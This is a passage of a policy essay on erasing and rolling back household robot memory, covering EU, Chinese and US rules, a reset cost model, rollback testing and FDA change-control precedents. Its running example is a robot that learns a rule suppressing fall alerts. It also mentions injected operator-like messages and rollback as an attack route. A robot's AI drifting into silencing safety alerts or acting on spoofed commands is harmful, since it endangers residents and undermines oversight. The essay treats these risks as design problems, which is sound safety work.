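The equivalent rules for machinery do not exist yet. The European Union has instructed the Commission to add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 19 on keeping automatically generated logs. Manufacturers may therefore have to keep more records, and those designing a robot's memory now should allow for this.

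The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or to assist users, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that remembers a favourite mug is a convenience, but it may become a safety component once it also stores a child's allergy and a robot relies on it to pack lunches. This is another reason to store the two kinds of fact separately.

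If a humanoid counts as a household appliance, it may fall outside both sets of rules. The new AI requirements will be in a regulation that excludes it. Under the Omnibus, a product also does not become high-risk merely because its radio needs an outside assessment.

### An accident followed by a reset

Suppose that in February 2028 the robot takes its shortcut carrying a full basket, and the grandmother falls on the stairs. That evening a parent, too upset to look at the robot, erases its memory. The next morning nobody can establish whether the robot detected her, how fast it was moving or why it chose that route.

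Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the parent had the right to erase "all data and settings". If the Machinery Regulation also covers the robot, the record of its safety decisions should have been kept for a year. The table lists the European rules for keeping data and those for erasing it.

| Rule | Applies from | Erasure | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | 2018 | Personal data on request, with exceptions | Only as long as the purpose requires |
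| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No rule | Missing evidence can count against the manufacturer |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No rule | Safety decisions for one year, interventions and safety software versions for five |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | All data and settings, by the user | Security-related activity, unless the user opts out |

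The GDPR addresses this conflict with an explicit exception to its right to erasure for data that the law requires to be kept. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement on permanent removal has no such exception, but the Act's requirements apply "where applicable", so a manufacturer could argue that they don't extend to a record that another EU law obliges it to keep. That seems the most sensible reading, since otherwise nobody could obey both laws. No court has had to decide this, because neither set of requirements applies yet.

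Manufacturers have a financial reason to keep evidence too. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, as Osborne Clarke summarises it, courts will presume a product was defective if evidence of its compliance is unavailable. They may also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for the injured person, as it could be after a reset. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but it would need records to do so. A claimant generally has three years to sue, so the one-year record could be gone before a case begins.

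One way to reconcile the two duties is to store the safety record separately from everything the robot remembers about the family. Like a flight recorder, it could log each safety decision with the time, the robot's speed, whether the sensors detected a person, the software version, and the text of any learned rule that affected the outcome. It would need no video, names or conversations. A full erasure would remove the household's memory and leave this small encrypted record. The robot couldn't use the record for planning, and it would be deleted automatically after a year.

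The wording of the learned rule matters most. Even after a reset had removed the rule, an entry such as "alert suppressed: she said she was fine" would show why the robot hadn't sent an alert. But the manufacturer might never record that entry if it doesn't regard fall alerts as a safety function. It should therefore log every decision not to send an alert.

The safety record should also be separate from the security log. The Cyber Resilience Act lets users opt out of having security-related activity recorded, such as access to data. If one file held both, a user who opted out for privacy reasons could unknowingly stop the robot from recording accidents.

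A delay before permanent erasure would preserve more. The robot could lose access to its memory at once while a sealed copy remained for, say, 30 days, in case someone reported an injury. The GDPR similarly lets people ask an organisation to stop using their data but keep it for a legal claim. But a person who wants a recording gone today would have to trust that the copy will stay sealed for a month. The erase screen should therefore offer both the delay and immediate erasure, with a warning for anyone who has recently had an accident.

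The family could also save its own copy of the robot's memory first. The safety record could include a digital fingerprint of that memory, which is a short code calculated from the file. Because altering the file would produce a different code, an investigator could confirm that the family's copy was genuine without the manufacturer ever having to hold it.

### China's proposed ethics standard

China is considering rules that come closer to requiring regular erasure. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on a plan to draft a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. The standard would require manufacturers to delete data within set time limits and to destroy all data irreversibly when a robot is scrapped. It would also require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data and automatic protection in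 private settings. According to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), manufacturers would also have to delete data at the user's request.

The ministry has published a proposed project for an ethics standard on humanoid robots, not a finished standard, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December, so it has no outcome yet. ABC Color reports that drafting is due to take 18 months, with manufacturers such as UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot taking part. The standard could affect many robots, since Global Times reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

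The published outlines don't specify the time limits or the data they would cover. A limit of a few days would suit recordings but not safety facts, unless the standard let a parent renew those facts. Because the limits are meant to protect privacy, the standard might let a robot keep a learned rule after the personal data behind it was erased.

The proposal treats emotional dependence separately from memory. Robots would have to remind users that they are robots the whole time they are switched on, and manufacturers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship. Robots would not be allowed to encourage users to depend on them, and users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. If this worked as intended, a family worried about the grandmother's attachment could turn the mode off without erasing anything.

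China would face the same conflict between erasure and evidence. The standard is also meant to make responsibility traceable, and every robot would carry a unique code that nobody could alter. But if an owner scrapped a robot after an accident and its data was irreversibly destroyed, investigators could use the code to identify the robot but would know little about what it had done.

### The United States

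In the United States, an owner's right to have data deleted depends largely on which state they live in. Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists 16 states, including California, Texas and Virginia, whose residents may have rights to see, correct or delete their data. Federal law on children's online privacy also lets parents have some data about children under 13 deleted. These laws cover data that companies hold, so they have little effect on what a reset button on the robot must erase.

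American courts expect anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence, and they can penalise a party that destroys it. A family that might sue after a serious fall should therefore not alter or erase the robot's memory before getting legal advice. The same duty could require the manufacturer to suspend automatic deletion on its servers.

### What Figure and 1X tell customers

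Figure's policy, in effect since 21 January 2026, covers the company's services in general, including its website. It lets Figure collect photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings, and use them to provide, customise and improve its services. Improvement includes research and product development. The policy includes no opt-out from that use.

Figure keeps personal data for as long as needed to provide services or for its business purposes, and may keep anonymous data for longer. Its policy sets no fixed period for keeping recordings. The policy also allows Figure to transfer personal data to another company in a merger or bankruptcy, which matters in a young industry where some manufacturers will probably fail. The company says it doesn't sell personal data or use it for targeted advertising.

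The policy's sections on retention and deletion don't mention a robot's memory or explain what a reset does to data on Figure's servers. An owner who reset the robot would have to ask Figure separately to delete that data, and would have a clear right to deletion only in some states.

Press reports differ on whether early buyers of 1X's NEO can use the opt-out from sharing training data that TechRadar described. This matters because 1X employees sometimes steer NEO remotely, watching through its cameras. A buyer should ask 1X to state in writing whether it can record a session at all and, separately, whether it can train on the recording.

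### Whose request counts

A single recording from a household robot can show a parent, a child, a grandmother and a visiting plumber. The Cyber Resilience Act gives the erase function to "users" but does not say whose choice takes priority. Under the GDPR, each person has rights over data about themselves, regardless of who bought the robot.

Guests are in the weakest position. They never agreed to the manufacturer's terms and may not notice that the robot is recording. If the recording stays in the home, the household exemption may leave them with no GDPR claim against the family. If it reaches the manufacturer, they can ask for its deletion, but they have to show that it is about them. Figure, for example, asks for enough information to verify this, such as contact or profile details, and a guest has no profile. The company could find the guest by running face recognition on everyone in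 its recordings, but that would be worse for privacy than keeping the guest's recording. Manufacturers would do better not to store guests' faces, or to give the robot a visitor mode that keeps nothing after the visit.

Figure asks people under 18 not to use its services or send it personal data, but a child who lives with a humanoid is in front of its cameras every day. A parent would normally make deletion requests for a young child. A 15-year-old may want to delete conversations that a parent wants to read, and the robot's owner account would usually let the parent decide. A manufacturer could give older children control over their own conversations while parents keep control of safety information.

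Adults can also disagree, as when the grandmother wants the record of her walking speed erased but her son wants it kept. The record is about her body, so her wish should normally prevail as long as she can make the decision. But she shouldn't be able to accidentally delete the record of the child's allergy when she clears her own data. A reasonable rule is that people can delete information about themselves without anyone's permission, but can't remove a protection for someone else on their own.

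Some records can't be divided this way. If a grandmother stumbles and a parent dismisses the alert, the entry concerns both of them. Removing the names would help in a large organisation, but in a family of four everyone would still know who was involved. If the grandmother wants the entry erased and the parent wants to find out why the alerts stopped, the robot could delete the description of her stumble and keep a record that someone dismissed an alert.

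The full erase function is the hardest to share among residents. If any user can use it, one resident can destroy everyone's data, including the evidence of an injury. If every adult has to agree, the function no longer meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that it be easy to use, and a controlling partner could refuse to let the other person delete months of surveillance. It is probably better to let any adult resident erase personal data immediately, with a notice to the others, but prevent anyone from erasing the sealed safety record. The notice could still put someone at risk from a violent partner, so the manufacturer would also need to give residents a private way to request deletion.

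## Choosing when to reset and how much

European law will soon give residents a way to erase everything a robot has stored, but it leaves them to decide when to use it. A family could choose never to reset its robot, to wipe everything on a schedule, or to wipe only the riskier stores on a schedule. It could also have the robot's software roll back when a test finds a fault, or reset the robot only when someone in the house asks.

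### Five policies in the example household

By day 90, the robot in the example household has the allergy record, a map, the faster route past the stairs and the rule about stumbles that its software wrote around day 60. The table assumes that the robot keeps all four in files and that any scheduled reset runs every 90 days.

| Policy | Nut allergy | Map | Route past the stairs | Rule about stumbles |
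| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reset | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays until someone notices a missing alert |
| Full reset on a schedule | Goes; a parent must enter it again | Goes; the robot maps the house again | Goes, but the robot may find it again | Goes after about 30 days in force; may return |
| Reset of risky stores on a schedule | Stays | Stays | Stays if the robot stores it in the map | Goes after about 30 days in force; may return |
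| Triggered rollback | Stays if it predates the checkpoint or is on a protected list | Returns to the checkpoint's version | Goes only if a test puts someone on the stairs | Goes soon after it appears, if a test covers it |
| Reset on request | Depends on the reset the family picks | Depends on the reset the family picks | Stays unless someone sees the danger | Stays until someone notices a missing alert |

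Never resetting the robot preserves everything it knows, which is reasonable if it can do little harm beyond bumping into furniture. In this household, though, the grandmother's safety would depend on someone noticing that an alert hadn't come.

A full reset on day 90 deletes the rule but also the allergy record, so the robot may be at its most dangerous when it packs lunch on day 91. The reset also deletes the stair route, but the robot found that route by looking for the quickest way to the laundry and will probably find it again in the same house.

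A selective reset keeps the map and the confirmed safety facts and clears learned rules, summaries and any changes to the weights. This protects the child but may not solve the problem with the stairs. If the robot stores its preferred route in the map, the route survives the reset. To clear the route and keep the map, the manufacturer would have to store the layout of the house separately from how the robot has learned to move through it.

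Triggered rollback can act soonest. If the software simulates a stumble every night, it could find the rule on the night the rule appears and restore the previous day's version of the rules. But the software would leave the stair route unchanged unless another test covered that route.

Resetting on request works well for events the family knows about, such as a lodger moving out or the family selling the robot. It works poorly for drift, because the parents were glad when the alerts stopped and had no reason to ask for a reset.

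### A simple cost model

A small model helps to show why the timing matters. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a household robot.

Suppose that each reset costs K in relearning, that faults arise at random at a rate of r per day, and that a fault costs c per day until the next reset. If the family resets the robot every T days, relearning costs K/T per day. When rT is small, the chance of a fault during one cycle is about rT, and a fault that starts at a random moment lasts T/2 days on average. Faults therefore add about rT × T/2 × c to each cycle, or rcT/2 per day:

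cost per day ≈ K/T + rcT/2

More frequent resets raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at T = √(2K/(rc)).

Suppose a full reset does K = 20 units of harm, a fault arises about once in 100 days (r = 0.01), and each fault does c = 10 units of harm per day, so two days of a fault do as much harm as one full reset. The best interval between resets is then 20 days, and the total harm is 2 units per day. If the family resets only the risky stores and K falls to 5, the best interval is 10 days and the harm is 1 unit per day. If a monitor finds each fault after two days and triggers a full reset, the harm is r(K + 2c), or about 0.4 units per day.

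| Policy | Relearning cost of each reset | Time between resets | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reset, in the long run | None | No resets | 10 |
| Full reset every 90 days | 20 | 90 days | 3.6 |
| Full reset at the best interval | 20 | 20 days | 2 |
| Risky stores only, at the best interval | 5 | 10 days | 1 |
| Full reset two days after each fault | 20 | About 100 days | 0.4 |

In the 90-day row, rT is too large for the approximation to be accurate, so the figure uses the exact average number of faulty days per cycle, T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r, which is about 31.

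The monitor works better than scheduled resets mainly because it avoids resetting healthy robots. With these numbers, 82% of 20-day cycles end without a fault, so about four in five scheduled resets erase useful memory without repairing anything.

### Where the model breaks down

The table is based on a monitor that never misses a fault, but real monitors miss some. A missed fault stays unless something else removes it, so the family could add scheduled resets as a backstop. If the monitor misses one fault in five, a full reset about every 45 days brings the total to roughly 1.2 per day. If both the triggered and the scheduled resets clear only the risky stores, the best interval for the backstop is about 22 days, and the total falls to about 0.65 per day. That combination is probably the best choice for the example household, though the model overstates its benefit a little, because monitors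 tend to miss the faults that nobody thought to test for, and some of those may be unusually harmful.

False alarms matter less than one might expect. In a simulated medical practice, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor gave about one false alarm for every correct warning. At that rate, needless full resets would add 0.2 per day. The monitor would have to give eight false alarms per real fault before it did as badly as the best schedule of full resets.

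The model also treats each fault as a new accident, but a family's own habits may keep causing the same one. If those habits teach the robot the same bad rule within five days of every reset, and a full reset follows two days later, the loss is 40 per week, or 5.7 per day. Resetting every 20 days raises the loss to 8.5 per day. No reset schedule changes the habits that cause the fault.

Some harm is irreversible. If the grandmother falls and nobody comes, erasing the rule the next morning doesn't help her. For this kind of harm, the number of days the robot is faulty matters more than the daily average. With the same numbers, the robot would be faulty for about 7 days a year with the monitor, 34 with a reset every 20 days and 124 with a reset every 90. Even 7 may be too many for fall alerts, which is a reason to keep such a rule from ever taking effect.

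Faults may also cluster just after a reset, when the robot has lost the facts that kept people safe. Suppose the missing allergy record and similar gaps add an average of 60 to the cost of each full reset. K is then 80, the best interval doubles to 40 days, and the daily cost doubles to 4. A family that responded to accidents soon after each reset by resetting more often would make things worse.

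The model assumes that a robot with a year of memories is no more likely to develop a new fault than one with a week of them. But in Shao and colleagues' customer-service test, the agent's safety held for 60 rounds and then collapsed. If faults generally become more likely as memories accumulate, scheduled resets would prevent some faults as well as clear existing ones, and the monitor's advantage over the schedule would shrink.

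### What a triggered rollback needs

A robot first needs checkpoints to return to. It could save one every night, with each memory store in a separate file, so that the family can return the rules to day 59 and keep today's record of where the medicines are. To find the last checkpoint before a fault appeared, the software can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 90 checkpoints, this takes about seven rounds, as long as the fault stayed in memory once it had appeared.

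Each round runs a fixed set of behaviour tests on a copy of the memory. Besides the simulated stumble with a blow to the head, the set should include a request for a children's snack, with no mention of nuts, and a person on the stairs while the robot is carrying a full laundry basket. It should also include ordinary jobs, such as finding a mug, because a rollback also fails if it makes the robot safe but useless.

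The software should run the whole set of tests before a rollback and again afterwards. The first run confirms the fault and records what still works. The second shows whether the fault has gone and whether the rollback has broken anything else. Without the first run, it would be unclear whether a failure in the second was there before the rollback.

One pass through the tests is not enough, because a language model may respond differently each time. If the robot passes the same test 30 times without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is feasible overnight in simulation but impractical for a parent who has to stage each stumble in the kitchen.

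The same kind of test can stop a bad rule before it becomes permanent. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a test for software agents that respond to a failure by writing themselves a rule to prevent it. A program outside the agent's control replays up to three such failures and up to two cases that previously went well, and scores the results from 0 to 1. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the score of at least one failure by 0.05 or more and lowers no other score by that much.

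Across 16 runs with four language models, the gate rejected 383 rules after replays. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. The rule about stumbles fits this pattern because it stops needless alerts but also suppresses the alert needed after a blow to the head. Software that checked only whether the family dismissed fewer alerts would have accepted it.

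Tayebati and colleagues also replay every stored case with all the accepted rules applied together, because two rules that are harmless separately can conflict. Agents with the full system scored higher on their tasks in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain.

A household version would need to be stricter. The gate replayed at most two previously successful cases at a time and didn't choose them for relevance, so it could easily have skipped the blow to the head. When it had nothing to replay, it monitored the agent's next three sessions and couldn't detect side effects. New rules also took effect during their trial, which is tolerable for an agent that books flights but not for one that handles fall alerts. A robot should try such a rule only in simulation. The scores also measured task success rather than safety.

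Once a test has found a fault, tracing its source requires logs that a person can read. In the example household, a good log would show the two dismissed alerts and when the software turned them into a rule. Without it, the parents could delete the rule and never learn that their own taps on the screen had produced it.

The last requirement is a way to restore confirmed safety facts. Suppose a parent told the robot on day 75 that the grandmother must not have grapefruit with her new tablets. Rolling the whole memory back to day 59 would delete that warning. Every rollback should therefore keep the newest version of the protected list, and the robot should show the list to a parent afterwards. Until the parent confirms it, the robot should not prepare food or hand anyone medicine.

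A reset should also preserve some information about the failure to help prevent a repeat. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that returns an agent and its digital working environment to an earlier checkpoint but gives the agent information from the failed attempt, so that it can try another way. A robot can't return a kitchen to an earlier state, but it could keep information about the failure. The safest way to do this is probably to add a test to the fixed set, because a note about the fault would be one more piece of text that the planner could apply too broadly.

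### Springdrift, an agent with a full record

Few agents combine checkpoints, readable logs and protected instructions. One that does is Springdrift, a program that keeps a software agent running for weeks to do research, write and answer email for one person. According to *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026), the program normally doesn't change or delete log entries, and it works out what the agent currently remembers by replaying them in order.

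Every five minutes, Springdrift saves the agent's entire state with git, a tool for tracking versions of files. The operator can return to any saved version or list what changed between two versions. On a household robot, comparing day 59 with day 61 would show the rule about stumbles as an added line. The operator can also use the logs to trace single decisions. Brady reconstructs 56 seconds of work from them, including six language model calls and five tool uses.

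Springdrift lowers its confidence in ordinary facts as they age, but its standing commitments don't fade. Confidence in a fact is c₀ × 2^(−t/h), where c₀ is the starting confidence, t is the fact's age in days and h is 30 by default. By day 90, confidence in an allergy recorded in the first week would have fallen by almost seven eighths. The operator writes the standing commitments in a separate file that the agent can't change while it runs. That file would be a better place for the allergy.

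The evidence for the design is thin. Brady ran one agent for one person over 23 days, and the agent worked on 19 of those days. Brady selected five episodes from 494 diary entries to illustrate what the agent could do, such as diagnosing a fault in its own record-keeping. The episodes concern diagnosis and continuity, and none tests whether restoring an earlier version corrects drift. The agent also had no body and did not share a home with children or grandparents.

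The trial suggests that storage is not an obstacle, since the logs took up only 41 megabytes. Privacy is more of an obstacle, as it is with SSGM's unalterable log. A home version could encrypt each resident's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request, but entries about two people would still be a problem.

### A precedent in medical software

Medical device regulators have already had to consider how to handle software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device.

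The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers use the plan to list the changes they intend to make, describe how they will test and release them, and assess the benefits and risks of those changes. The 2025 version keeps these three parts.

The FDA's guidance covers software that updates itself automatically and software that changes differently in each clinic or for each patient. The second kind is similar to a robot that learns one family's home. The FDA suggests setting boundaries in advance for automatic changes. It wants the manufacturer to say which local conditions justify a local change, and how often it expects changes of any kind.

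Its advice on testing applies to household robots almost unchanged. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original catches a slow decline. If a robot's score on the fall-alert test drops by 0.04 at every update and the largest allowed drop is 0.05, ten updates can each pass the comparison with the previous version but together lower the score by 0.4.

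If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the result and not release the change. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, whether users can opt out of an update, and how the manufacturer will check critical safety features such as alarms after an update. For the example household, this check would mean testing the fall alert after every update, including those that seem unrelated to falls.

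The FDA's approach is to limit what may change, test every change and undo it if necessary, without periodically erasing what the software has learned. A similar plan for a household robot might let it learn where objects are and when the family eats, but require a person's approval for any change to alerts.

The precedent is limited because most household robots are not medical devices, and the FDA's guidance isn't binding even on companies that make medical devices. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Learned object positions could meet that standard, unlike months of free-form notes.

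The FDA is now considering how to regulate software that fits such plans less easily. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Such devices may keep adjusting to local data and their users after release, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer may also not control the underlying model, so the device's behaviour could change when another company updates that model. A robot maker that relied on another company's language model would have the same problem.

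Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that manufacturers normally retest a device after changing its design, but generative AI may drift without a distinct change that would prompt a test. The discussion paper's suggestions include repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for declining performance. This is a good argument for testing household robots on a schedule, but it doesn't show that their memory should be erased on a schedule.

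### Who should hold the reset

A family has a better claim than the manufacturer to decide what its robot forgets. The family knows its own members, lives with the results and may need the reset to work after the manufacturer has gone out of business, as the maker of Moxie did. But a family can't see that the same fault has appeared in a thousand other homes. It may also choose the wrong remedy, such as a factory reset to remove one bad rule.

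The manufacturer has the tests, the original weights and reports from many homes, and it could correct a widespread fault overnight. But it could also erase the wrong memories remotely, or change a companion that someone is attached to, as Replika's update did. After an accident, it would benefit if the evidence disappeared. A family that pays for its robot by the month may not own it, and the contract could give the company the final decision on resets.

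The manufacturer and the family could divide the authority to reset the robot according to how easily each action can be undone. The manufacturer could suspend a learned rule or skill immediately and without asking, because the family would lose nothing permanently if the suspension were a mistake. Either could roll back learned rules if the robot first saves its current state. Only someone who lives in the home could decide to erase household memory permanently. The manufacturer could reinstall its own tested weights for safety reasons, but it should tell the family what will change, including how the robot speaks.

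If a family refuses a safety rollback, the robot should stop doing the affected task, such as carrying laundry near the stairs, and continue with its other tasks. This respects the family's choice about its data without leaving a known hazard in place.

The robot's software should be able to propose a reset but not authorise or block one. Tayebati and colleagues kept their tests and the record of approved rules where the agent could not edit them. Springdrift's agent discovered that helper programs could insert messages that looked as though the operator had typed them, and Brady removed the function responsible. A household robot should therefore accept a reset only from a physical control or a signed-in app, because dialogue on the television might otherwise trigger one.

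The record of who may give the robot orders needs the same protection as the safety facts. Suppose the parents removed a former babysitter's access on day 80. A full rollback to day 59 would restore it, so a babysitter who could trigger a rollback could regain access. Ding and colleagues therefore list rollback as something an attacker might exploit. The robot should keep the latest permissions whichever checkpoint it returns to.

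The grandmother may not own the robot or the account that controls it. The robot should tell her whenever anyone changes the rule for alerts, because she needs to know whether someone will come if she falls.
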